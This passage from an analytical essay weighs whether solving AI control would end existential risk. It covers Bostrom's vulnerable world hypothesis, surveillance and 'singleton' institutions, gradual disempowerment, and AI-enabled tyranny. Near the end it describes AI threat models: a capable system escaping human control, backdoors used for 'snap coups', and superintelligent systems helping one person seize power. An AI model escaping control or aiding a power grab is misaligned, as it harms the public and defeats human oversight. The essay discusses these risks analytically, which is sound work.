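Thorstad explicitly left out one argument for the hypothesis, which is that AI might end the dangerous period itself, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity that can manage the other risks. This is a large omission because many people believe in the time of perils for that reason. In a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, David Bernard quoted the researcher Carl Shulman, who thought the risk of existential catastrophe was quite likely to approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survived, partly because aligned AI would block other threats. Shulman put the chance of reaching such a robust state above 50%, similar to Christiano's estimate of q.

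Bernard was more doubtful. He listed 18 premises that the full case for the overwhelming value of reducing existential risk might need, and suggested that their combined probability could be below 1%. Many of them concern ethics or how good the future will be, which don't affect q. Five are directly about whether aligned AI would make the world safe:

- It is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks.
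- It also stops anyone from deploying misaligned AI later.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- No bad actor ever controls an AI that faithfully does what its developers want.
- There are no unknown dangers that it fails to foresee.

If the five premises were independent and each 80% likely, the probability that all of them hold would be about 33%. At 60% each, it would be about 8%. These figures are only illustrations, and multiplying probably makes the outlook seem too bleak. An AI that could handle every other risk would also be good at stopping misaligned AI, so the premises tend to be true or false together. Bernard said that they do not form a logical argument and that a reader could reasonably reject some of them. For instance, "No bad actor ever" is surely too strong if everyone else's AI systems could contain one.

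A defender of the hypothesis can also accept that it has a low probability and argue that the possible value is still very large. If q is only 1%, removing the AI half in the earlier example is worth about 1.5v. But if the risk in the safe period is one in a million per century instead of one in a thousand, removing it is worth about 1,000v at the same q. Bernard warned that this reasoning can become fanatical, with tiny probabilities of vast rewards deciding everything. The reasoning also does little to settle whether to work on AI control or on institutions, because the value of both depends on the same long future.

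### What could keep risk high after AI is under control

Suppose that engineers solve the control problem completely and cheaply, and every AI system does what its operator wants. At least four dangers remain.

The most obvious later danger is a destructive physical technology, such as an engineered pathogen that is easier to make than to stop. Bernard saw two ways for a world with advanced AI to survive such a technology. Either technology turns out to favour defence, or AI prevents people from using the weapons, though this might require more surveillance than anyone would accept.

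Arms races remain a danger even if AI systems are aligned. If two hostile governments each have perfectly obedient AI, both can order it to build weapons, and both systems would be working as their operators intended. Bernard thought that great-power war might be harder for AI to prevent than many natural disasters, and that AI could make war even harder to prevent by accelerating arms races. Solving the control problem removes the risk that the weapons turn on their owners, but it doesn't remove the owners' reasons to fear each other.

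A small group could also use obedient AI to seize power. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. Obedient AI that can do all of their jobs would remove this check on dictators' power. The resulting regime might be very good at preventing extinction, so it would count as safe in Thorstad's models, where extinction is the only catastrophe. But if the regime lasted, it could itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

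The remaining danger doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people's work. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, so companies mostly sell to people who earn their money by working. Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, wages no longer give ordinary people a share of what the economy produces. Firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to keep its citizens educated, healthy or represented.

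Kulveit and colleagues expected that people would find it difficult to respond by voting for redistribution, because each loss of influence makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which brings them more favourable laws and more profit. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but no longer decide where the economy is going. In the worse one, AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues concluded that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

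It is debatable how much of this argument would still hold if the control problem were completely solved. If every AI faithfully served a human operator, some humans would still own the companies and command the machines. They could ask their AI systems whether current policies will leave their grandchildren powerless, and get an honest answer. Kulveit and colleagues replied in part that AI labour may be too fast and complex for people to oversee, and that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, but both sound like failures of control, at least in Christiano's broad sense. The argument clearly still holds for people who don't own AI. Their labour gave them much of their bargaining power, and they wouldn't regain it just because AI systems obeyed their owners.

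Critics have also questioned the gradual disempowerment scenario. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of it assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Recent progress makes that assumption easier to accept, but it doesn't show how quickly firms and governments will hand decisions over to AI, or whether voters will let them.

The danger matters for Christiano's argument because it threatens the process that is supposed to rescue humanity later. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) restricts the hopeful Kuznets-curve result to an economy with humans still in charge, and warns that safety measures may never come if an AI's values are locked in before anyone recognizes the risk. Similarly, people can improve their institutions after AI only if they still have enough power to change them. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of coordinating in each later century made removing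 the AI half worth 36v. If people get that chance only once, because they have lost their influence by the following century, removing the AI half is worth about 10v.

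## What robustness to the worst technologies demands of institutions

People who keep their influence after AI arrives still have to work out which institutions to build. In his reply to the reader who brought up Magneto, Christiano set the standard that an orderly society should be "robust to even the worst technological developments", including any simple invention that destroys the world.

He didn't explain what makes one technology worse than another. A weapon might be worse because more people can make it, because its owners have stronger reasons to use it, or because nobody realizes that it is a weapon. These dangers call for different institutions, since a police force that can find a lone virus-maker can't stop two governments from going to war.

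### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it "sufficiently exits" the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition is roughly the present state of the world, and it has three features:

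- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to break the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes what the group is doing.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when they affect the vital security interests of states.
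- **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments pursue money, power or comfort. A few, the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP lasting over a decade. Today, 15% of the population is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, 15% is more than twice the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less and mostly recovered within a few years.

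This threshold is still far short of extinction. Bostrom chose it to identify when the danger would justify drastic changes in government, and even people who hate surveillance might accept much more of it to prevent the destruction of whole regions. But with a threshold this low, his hypothesis could be true while Christiano's "doomed anyway" is false. A plague that killed a fifth of humanity would count as devastation and leave more than six billion survivors, who might well recover. Bostrom mentioned a stricter version that covers only existential catastrophes, and the delay argument depends on something close to it.

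He considered the hypothesis an open question, but thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four ways to draw a black ball

Bostrom sorted the possible dangers into four types and named each one after an imaginary example.

In the "easy nukes" scenario (Type-1), the physicist Leo Szilard discovers that anyone can set off a nuclear chain reaction with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. The people who use this discovery belong to the apocalyptic residual, and their motives include hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity. None of them could easily devastate civilization alone, but hundreds of them might each destroy a city without coordinating. States would need preventive policing to catch people while they are still preparing an attack. If one attack could kill billions, every state would need such policing, so some global authority would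 also have to be able to deal with a state that refused.

The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. Bostrom thought that most cities would probably survive if it took five semi-skilled people a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But he expected civilization to last only a few years if the same effort could produce a pathogen that kills billions after a single release.

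The actors in "safe first strike" (Type-2a) are governments with fairly ordinary motives. By the mid-1960s, each superpower could hit back after a surprise nuclear attack, partly because the attacker was unlikely to find all of its missile submarines. Bostrom imagined a world where a technology makes submarines easy to track and missile launches are very hard to detect. Each government would then have a reason to strike first, for fear that the other might. Better domestic policing wouldn't solve this problem and might make it worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing and conscripting their citizens. Solving it would take global governance strong enough to ban the weapons and inspect every country for them.

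In "worse global warming" (Type-2b), the damage comes from ordinary people rather than from a madman or a frightened government. Suppose the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so people faced 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of three. Billions of people would still save money by burning fuel, and each would do little harm. A global institution would have to make every state regulate its emissions. It wouldn't need to watch everybody, because dangerous levels take time to build up, officials can punish polluters afterwards and, as with ozone-destroying chemicals, a few violators don't matter.

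In the "surprising strangelets" scenario (Type-0), physicists check an experiment, conclude that it is safe, and run it, and it converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. The designers of the American Castle Bravo bomb, tested in 1954, made a similar mistake. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. Bostrom reserved Type-0 for bad luck, where even a well-coordinated world would have gone ahead.

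That definition shows that Christiano's standard is incomplete. A world authority could stop the physicists but would have no reason to. To be robust to this sort of technology, a society also has to know what to stop. That requires slow, careful risk assessment and the power to hold back less cautious researchers while it is under way. Bostrom accordingly claimed only that strong policing and strong global governance would together be enough for *most* vulnerabilities.

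### Why a few attackers are enough

Easy nukes and their biological equivalents require the most reliable policing. The following illustration uses invented numbers to show why. Suppose that a million people are able to make a virus that would end civilization, and that each of them has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any given year, independently of the others. The probability of at least one attempt in a year is

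1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

If every attempt succeeds unless somebody stops it, keeping the risk to 0.1% a year means stopping 99.9% of attempts. Stopping 99% of them, which is far more than any police force manages with murders, would leave a risk of about 1% a year, or 63% over a century.

The required reliability depends heavily on how many people have the ability:

| People able to do it | Average attempts per year | Chance of at least one attempt in a year | Share to stop for a 0.1% yearly risk |
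|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | none |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 99.9% |
| 100 million | 100 | almost 100% | 99.999% |

It is probably too optimistic to assume that people act independently, because Bostrom expected one attack to give other people the idea. The assumption that every attempt works, however, is too pessimistic. If nine in ten attempts would fail anyway, the police in the million-person case could let through ten times as many and would have to stop only 99% of attempts.

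### Why milder measures fall short

Before turning to policing and global governance, Bostrom considered several less drastic responses.

One option is to give up the technology. He defined "technology" broadly enough to include scientific ideas and ways of organizing people, so halting it would mean ending almost all invention everywhere. He thought this was unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Giving up a few dangerous lines of research makes more sense. His example was the use of lasers to enrich uranium, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would also make it easier to produce bomb material in a small plant. Slowing such work can buy time for protective technologies, but it doesn't solve the problem if destruction remains easier than defence.

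Another response is to change what people want. Bostrom estimated that halving the apocalyptic residual, the pool of potential attackers, would cut the risk from easy-nukes technologies by only about 5–10%. Nobody knows in advance whether devastating civilization with a new technology would take one attacker or thousands, and he treated each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the pool might therefore roughly halve the number of attacks, but it probably wouldn't make the difference between enough attackers to devastate civilization and too few.

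If one person in a million belongs to the residual, it has about 8,000 members worldwide. Halving that number saves civilization if the technology requires between 4,000 and 8,000 attackers, but not if it requires fewer. On a logarithmic scale from 1 to 8,000, the range from 4,000 to 8,000 takes up log 2 / log 8,000, or about 8%. Bostrom did not present this calculation, but an estimate like his could come from it. In the illustration with a million capable people, where one attacker is enough, halving the residual would only lengthen the average wait for the first attempt from one year to two.

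Changing motives is more promising where few people are involved. A technology that made a first strike safe for the attacker would be much less alarming if the two governments got along as well as Finland's and Sweden's do. As long as a new biological technique requires a specialist laboratory, employers can screen the people who work there.

Secrecy fails in the Szilard example because he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the government closes every physics department, the students who lose their places will wonder what the danger was, and some will work it out. Scientists in other countries will also make the discovery independently.

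Deterrence works on people who want to avoid prison, but some members of the apocalyptic residual would, by definition, go ahead even if they were certain to be caught.

A society may have to build whatever institutions it chooses before it knows that it needs them. Bostrom imagined a laboratory publishing a result one week and a blogger explaining the next week how anybody could use it for mass destruction. Society might have hours or days of warning, but he expected a reliable surveillance system to take many years to set up. This mismatch lowers q, the chance that humanity coordinates after AI but before the later hurdle. A near miss could frighten governments into acting, but the most dangerous technologies might not produce one.

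### Where dangerous AI fits

Bostrom put a race to build superintelligence in the same category as the safe first strike. The leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival who would take even greater risks. Everybody might prefer a slower race, but no developer can slow the others by stopping.

Even without a race, AI could destroy civilization by accident, as in the "surprising strangelets" scenario. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a "state of vulnerability", in which a very capable AI system has, or could get, enough resources and permissions to escape human control. This state may cause no harm until misalignment or a malfunction triggers a disaster. Many firms and agencies could create it by each giving the system a little more access because it was useful, without any single decision looking reckless.

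AI would resemble easy nukes if a small group could build a dangerous system or use an obedient one to make some other weapon. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen worried about an obedient superintelligence working for a group like Aum Shinrikyo, a doomsday cult that tried in the 1980s and 1990s to obtain weapons that could kill nearly everyone. Much weaker AI could also move the world down the table above by increasing the number of capable people. In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen cited a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic pathogen.

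Gradual disempowerment is closest to worse global warming. Each firm gains by replacing its workers with AI, and no single firm does much damage.

Solving the control problem would prevent the accident and make the race much less deadly, but misuse and disempowerment would remain.

The typology also casts doubt on the assumption in Christiano's model that institutions able to stop dangerous AI could stop the next danger too. If only a few companies and governments could build dangerous AI, a treaty between them with strict inspections might be enough to prevent it, but that treaty would not stop a biology student with a virus. In the optimistic case, P1 is 0.1 and P2 is 0.55. If institutions that stop AI have only a 50% chance of also being ready for the virus, humanity's chance of surviving both dangers without a solution to the control problem falls from 0.1 to 0.05. If P2 stays the same,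 a solution then raises the chance of survival by 0.5 instead of 0.45. The change is small here, but it strengthens the case for work on control.

### Do such technologies exist?

In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson was sceptical of the belief, held by many people in the technology industry, that small groups were becoming able to do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers. He had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend. Hanson also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how lethal different weapons are in theory. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but per dollar, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

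This is reasonable evidence against a steady slide towards easy nukes, but weaker evidence against a sudden jump. A chart of the largest bombs up to 1940 would have given no hint of Hiroshima. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the US Navy's weapons well, said the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, thought Leahy's doubt was quite natural. To someone who doesn't know a lot of modern physics, it seems absurd that pushing two lumps of metal together could destroy a city.

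Another argument for scepticism is that if it were easy to destroy the planet, it would already have happened by chance. Nielsen replied that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter have arisen by chance, whereas a scientist who understands a material can search directly for the dangerous ones. He imagined a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, but once the inhabitants had learned enough chemistry, one of them could start a fire that spread through the sand and consumed everything in its path. Nielsen had made only basic checks of the chemistry. Even if the chemistry is right, the example shows only that a vulnerable world can look safe to its inhabitants, not that ours is vulnerable.

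It is hard to see what evidence could settle the question, since the hypothesis concerns all the technologies people might ever invent. Nielsen suspected that people answer it mostly from professional intuition. Physicists and chemists have often seen simple rules produce shocking results, while economists have not. His own intuition, as a physicist, was that somebody will probably discover "recipes for ruin", his term for cheap and simple instructions for causing a catastrophe.

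He later decided it was better to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether it is vulnerable. *Which Future?* describes a spectrum of vulnerability along which the world moves as its technology and institutions change. A virus that would devastate one population may be harmless in another that is already immune. His 2024 essay calls a recipe "dominant" if it is extremely difficult to defend against in any environment. A cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface would be dominant, though he found the example implausible. Christiano's standard is necessary only if dominant recipes exist and people are likely to find them. A society can also protect itself against other recipes by becoming harder to hurt.

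### How many people would use them?

Even a very dangerous technology does little harm if nobody wants to use it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' article *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) compared a world in which almost everyone has access to many world-destroying weapons with one in which a quarter of the population has access to a single weapon. It argued that the people matter at least as much as the weapons, although the world with one weapon would clearly be safer if only the weapons mattered. The arithmetic above supports this, since a thousand people who each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking are as dangerous as a million people with a one-in-a-million chance each.

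The essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives several reasons to think that the apocalyptic residual is small. Most terrorists want something other than the end of the world, so governments can sometimes negotiate with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are much rarer and probably less competent and less well connected. Only those who also have the necessary knowledge and equipment are dangerous. The essay also points out that terrible attacks already seem fairly easy yet rarely happen, so either such attacks are harder than they look, the attackers are less able, or existing defences work better than people think.

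Aum Shinrikyo shows that some people do want to kill nearly everyone, and that they can be organized. The group failed, which fits the essay's point about competence. But competence would matter less if a technology made mass killing easy, so past failures are a poor guide to the case that worries Bostrom most.

The size of the residual can also change. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize a significant fraction of it. Ye Wenjie is an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The concern is sensible, though a novel is weak evidence about real terrorists. If harsh surveillance doubled the number of people who wanted to destroy civilization, the police in the million-person example would have to stop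 99.95% of attempts instead of 99.9%.

Other researchers doubt that lone fanatics should get so much attention. *Who Shapes Global Risk* notes that the power to cause a global catastrophe usually belongs to very few groups, and gives the example of a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, which ordinary people can neither start nor prevent. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, recommended studying would-be destroyers alongside what Luke Kemp calls "Agents of Doom", those who would be most responsible for a catastrophe. If these are mostly governments and large companies, global governance matters more than watching individuals.

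The case for near-perfect policing depends on how likely each capable person is to attack in a given year, which nobody has measured. The illustration used a chance of one in a million. If the chance is one in a billion, a million capable people would make an average of one attempt every thousand years, and the risk would be 0.1% a year even without policing.

### Settling for partial robustness

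Bostrom suggested that people who want to make civilization safer might start with partial measures in the areas where black balls seem most likely, such as background checks for some laboratory staff and better monitoring of disease outbreaks. He warned that these measures cover only some scenarios and might be temporary.

Partial measures can add up to more than he implied. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* recommends a "Swiss cheese" defence, in which several imperfect layers cover one another's gaps. If three independent layers each stop 90% of attempts, together they stop the 99.9% that the earlier example required. Real layers are less independent, since an attacker clever enough to get past one is more likely to get past the others. But a society with three layers doesn't need any single institution to be almost perfect, or the people who run that institution to be trustworthy.

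Americans rely on building materials, alarms, inspections and fire codes to protect them from fire, and as of 2014 they were spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. As Nielsen pointed out, nobody tries to make matches that can't burn down houses. Similar spending on vaccines, air filtration and protective equipment might make a catastrophic pathogen manageable.

The online discussion of the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* is largely about whether such antidotes would be enough. A critic objected that inventing an antidote is different from having it in place, since protection has to work everywhere and all the time, while an attacker may need to succeed only once, in one place. The essay's author replied that the deciding factor is relative cost, so a virus costing $5 per infection might call for a vaccine costing $1 per dose. Another commenter pointed out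 that if masks and vaccines can stop a virus, it was never a black ball.

That last reply protects Bostrom's definition but makes his hypothesis less useful for guiding policy, because people can't tell in advance which technologies are black balls. They have to prepare for a range of dangers, most of them probably less severe than the worst. In the model with many later hurdles, partial defences lower d, the chance that a hurdle is fatal to an uncoordinated world. If q is 0.2, lowering d from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the chance of lasting safety from 0.45 to 0.71, even if humanity gets no better at coordinating.

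Partial defences help least against a dominant recipe that many people can follow. In the million-person illustration, stopping 90% of attempts lengthens the average wait for the first success from one year to ten.

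## Restricting equipment, watching people, and the risk of tyranny

If a million people could make a virus that ends civilization, the authorities could keep them from getting the equipment, or watch everyone and step in when somebody started making one. Christiano sketched an institution that guards equipment and Bostrom sketched one that watches people, though neither said anyone should build these institutions.

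### Guarding the equipment

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control effectively the main features of its territory, including taxes. A world democracy, a world dictatorship, or a moral code that people everywhere enforced on each other would qualify. A superintelligent singleton might do so little beyond keeping the peace that people would hardly notice it.

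Christiano's "singleton-lite" would monopolize the newest technology as a state monopolizes force. In the comments on *Recent AI control posts*, he explained how it would prevent dangerous AI:

- Nobody else can run a powerful AI, because the agency controls all the powerful computers.
- Nobody else can build a powerful computer, because it controls all semiconductor manufacturing.
- Nobody else can build a chip factory, because it controls all advanced manufacturing and chemical synthesis.

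Anyone who wanted to build dangerous AI would first have to recreate an entire industry in secret. The agency would mostly guard factories, chip plants and data centres, and use force against criminals who tried to set up their own. Setting these up takes so many people that, in Christiano's view, the agency would only have to watch groups of hundreds of criminals, as police forces already do, and could ignore lone fanatics.

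In the earlier illustration, a thousand capable people posed a risk of 0.1% a year without any policing, while a million made it necessary to stop 99.9% of attempts to keep the risk that low. The singleton-lite works by reducing the number of capable people, though not to zero, since the agency's own staff can still use the equipment.

Several readers took Christiano's cut-off date of 1950 to mean that the agency would confiscate everybody's computers. He explained that the date was only an analogy. If an agency had formed in 1935 and kept later inventions to itself, nobody else would have powerful computers today. A real agency would form gradually in the future and might control, say, everything invented after 2040. Most people in 2060 would still have their old laptops, but not whatever had replaced them.

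A cut-off date can be applied without knowing which inventions are dangerous, but it also withholds harmless ones. A narrower agency would have to know what to guard. Ćirković proposed mapping the "tech tree", meaning which technologies lead to which others, so that people could find the dangerous branches before reaching them. He compared this to a car mechanic finding a fault without knowing every part. The comparison understates the difficulty, because mechanics learn from cars that have already broken down. Ćirković recognized that the most surprising inventions may have little connection to existing knowledge, and replied that experts have often been wrong to call a problem impossible. That is true, but it doesn't explain how to map the tech tree.

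Governments could also apply the idea to one industry at a time. Bostrom suggested that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that laboratories no longer buy their own synthesis machines. Researchers would still get their DNA, but the companies would see each order and could refuse to make part of a dangerous virus.

### Watching the people

Christiano noted that a society could instead leave technology unrestricted and rely on intrusive surveillance. He thought people would be much better off if nobody had powerful computers than if everybody had them and was closely watched.

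Bostrom described a possible surveillance system, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers who ignore repeated warnings may be arrested. People may remove the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors check on the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, as a reminder of the other ways a government could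 use the system.

He calculated that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He didn't predict that the price would fall to $140, though he thought the system might soon be affordable. At $140 per person, the system would probably save money, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

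Whether it would stop a catastrophic attack depends on three questions:

- **How long does preparation take?** If five people need a year to make a pathogen, officers have months in which to notice them. If one person needs ten minutes, the police may arrive too late.
- **How visible is it?** Encryption would not hide a plan, since the tag can see what its wearer types. But it can't see what they are thinking.
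- **Can officers tell it apart from innocent behaviour?** A scientist who grows a virus to test a vaccine may make the same movements as a terrorist.

The last question is probably the hardest, because nearly everybody is innocent. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the software wrongly flags one wearer in 100,000 each day, giving officers 80,000 false alarms. If each took 15 minutes to review, 2,500 officers working eight-hour shifts could handle them all, which is a tiny number for a world police force. But if the officers detained one in a hundred of the people wrongly flagged, they would detain 800 innocent people a day.

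Bostrom also considered what governments might do without universal monitoring, such as imprisoning anyone who seemed to have more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. He expected that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Even this policy would require very good evidence. If one person in a million is a would-be attacker, the police could reach the 1% threshold only by finding signs that make a suspect 10,000 times more likely than average to be one.

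### What each design would miss

Some technologies would defeat both systems:

| Danger | Guarding equipment | Watching people |
|---|---|---|
| AI that needs a large data centre | Works if the agency controls the chips | Works, but watches far more people than necessary |
| Virus that needs a specialist laboratory | Works if the agency controls the laboratories | Works if officers can distinguish it from medical research |
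| Bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Fails, because everyone has the parts | Works only if assembly is slow or conspicuous |
| Dangerous AI that runs on an old laptop | Fails | Works only if officers recognize the program |
| Nuclear first strike by a government | Works only if the agency can disarm governments | Fails, because the government is in charge of the watching |
| Accident in an experiment that everyone thought safe | Fails | Fails |

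In his thought experiment about easy nuclear weapons, Bostrom described what might happen if a government tried to take away the glass and batteries needed to make a bomb. It could ban glass production and seize existing panes, but broken glass would remain scattered around, and some people would hide batteries before the police could collect them. To enforce the ban, the government would raid homes, pay informers and perhaps execute offenders on the spot. Bostrom called this the optimistic scenario, though many cities would still be destroyed.

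So restricting equipment spares people from intensive surveillance only if the equipment is hard to make and the agency takes control of it before it spreads. This is a serious limitation for AI, because more efficient methods let developers build a system of a given ability with less computing power. A computer that was once harmless may therefore become dangerous, and the agency would have to keep lowering its definition of a powerful computer until it covered machines that people already owned. A cut-off date in 2040 would also come too late for any virus that someone could make with the laboratory equipment of 2026.

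### Agreement between states

Even if the Panopticon worked perfectly in every country that adopted it, it might not protect the world from a pathogen released in a country that hadn't. If 195 states each had an independent 99% chance of building a working system, the chance that all of them would succeed would be 0.99¹⁹⁵, or about 14%.

Some states might refuse to build one, perhaps because their constitutions protect privacy. Bostrom compared such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if its government was admirable in other ways. The comparison is harsh on a country that respects its citizens' rights, but it follows from the assumption that one release could kill billions. A milder form of the problem already exists in biology, where rules on access to dangerous pathogens differ between countries, so a malicious researcher can look for a country with laxer rules.

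Surveillance also doesn't remove a government's reasons to attack another, although it might make arms treaties easier to verify. Preventing such attacks would still require a global institution that could ban weapons and inspect for them. Bostrom suggested that this institution could keep a nuclear arsenal in case anyone tried to rebuild theirs.

The singleton-lite seems to avoid this problem only because Christiano's sketch begins with the agency already in charge. Governments would first have to hand over their most advanced factories, or somebody would have to take them. Bostrom acknowledged in 2005 that creating a singleton by force could be damaging and risky if its opponents were powerful. In his later paper he added that a single superpower could provide enough protection from dangerous technology if it became so dominant that it could impose a solution in an emergency. This might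 happen sooner than a treaty, but nobody outside the superpower would have agreed to it.

### Liberty, stagnation and the nuclear comparison

One of Christiano's readers called the singleton-lite a "dystopic nightmare" and said, apparently in earnest, that they would prefer destruction by AI. Others noted that voters can remove a government and amend a constitution or an EU treaty, and asked how they would remove this agency. They also asked what would counterbalance its power if it alone had advanced technology.

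Christiano didn't see why the agency had to be any more of a dictatorship than other governments, and pointed out that a democracy can pass and enforce laws without becoming one. This partly answers the question about removal, since voters could replace the agency's directors while leaving its monopoly intact. But the directors would control machines that they could use to stay in office after losing an election. When a reader pressed him on the agency's power, Christiano said that he had objections but didn't think the comment thread was a good place to continue.

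He also asked how the arrangement differed from state control of nuclear weapons in its effect on liberty. The comparison is a good one for private citizens, few of whom feel oppressed because they can't own a nuclear bomb. Another comment extended it to nuclear power, where regulated plants supply electricity to the public. Regulated companies and laboratories could similarly use powerful computers if they showed that they weren't building dangerous AI. People would then give up direct access to the technology but keep many of its benefits.

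The comparison is weaker on the balance of power. Nine states have nuclear weapons, so a state that abuses its power still has to worry about the others. The singleton-lite would have no equal. Computers are also far more useful in everyday life than bombs. One reader pointed out that technology developed after 1950 includes the internet and nearly all of modern medicine, and another said that nuclear controls had held back peaceful nuclear technology without stopping determined states. Christiano agreed that the controls had stopped most but not all countries from getting the bomb.

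How much the economy would stagnate depends on what the agency shares. If the agency improved its own technology by 2% a year while everyone else's stayed the same, it would be twice as productive as the outside world after 35 years and about seven times as productive after a century. It could avoid this gap by releasing every invention it judged safe. But an agency worried about rivals would be tempted to withhold even harmless inventions, since a better factory makes any competitor stronger.

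The Panopticon has the advantage of letting people keep their computers and laboratories, though someone would always be watching them. Bostrom argued that near-perfect policing, combined with effective global governance, would make it safe to continue most scientific and technological development. He listed likely drawbacks, including that people might become more guarded and conventional, and that an intolerant majority could use surveillance to impose its views on everyone. Someone who cares mostly about privacy will probably prefer the singleton-lite, but the Panopticon may appeal more to people who care mostly about the freedom to invent.

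When Christiano was accused of promoting an authoritarian state, he replied that he had said "we can imagine X", not "we should strive to create X". This is a fair defence of his argument about AI control, because he introduced the singleton-lite to show that coordination without advanced AI was possible, and even a repulsive example can show that. But it doesn't show that anyone would agree to the arrangement. If most people find it repulsive, governments are less likely to achieve adequate coordination, either before AI or after it.

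### Tyranny that nobody can reverse

Bostrom listed several reasons why states that turned bad have often recovered. A badly run state may fall behind its competitors or be invaded. Some of its people can leave, and ideas and inventions from abroad reach the rest. Reformers can point to a happier country next door. None of this would help under a bad singleton because, he wrote, "All the eggs are in one basket." He suggested that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies to reduce the risk. He also thought surveillance and other security technologies could let a singleton last forever, in which case a bad one would be an existential catastrophe.

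AI makes this worry more concrete. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how one might begin. The first developer of superintelligence could use it to shut down every rival AI programme by force, making that developer's dominance permanent. The result would be much like a singleton-lite established without negotiations.

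Control of the AI could also pass suddenly to someone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns of "snap coups", in which a hacker or an engineer puts a backdoor into a superintelligent system and takes control from whoever was using it. It also quotes the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who imagined an extreme case where one person has access to millions of superintelligent systems that all help that person seize power. These systems could plan strategy, write propaganda and search a constitution for legal loopholes.

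*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) identifies three groups that might turn an automated army against its own country: foreign enemies, employees of the companies that built it, and leaders already in office, in a "self-coup". Foreign enemies would find hacking especially attractive because it could give them command of the army as well as deprive the country of it. Hacking the Panopticon would be attractive for the same reason, since a successful hacker would know where every one of the government's defenders was, while bombing a monitoring station would only blind the government.

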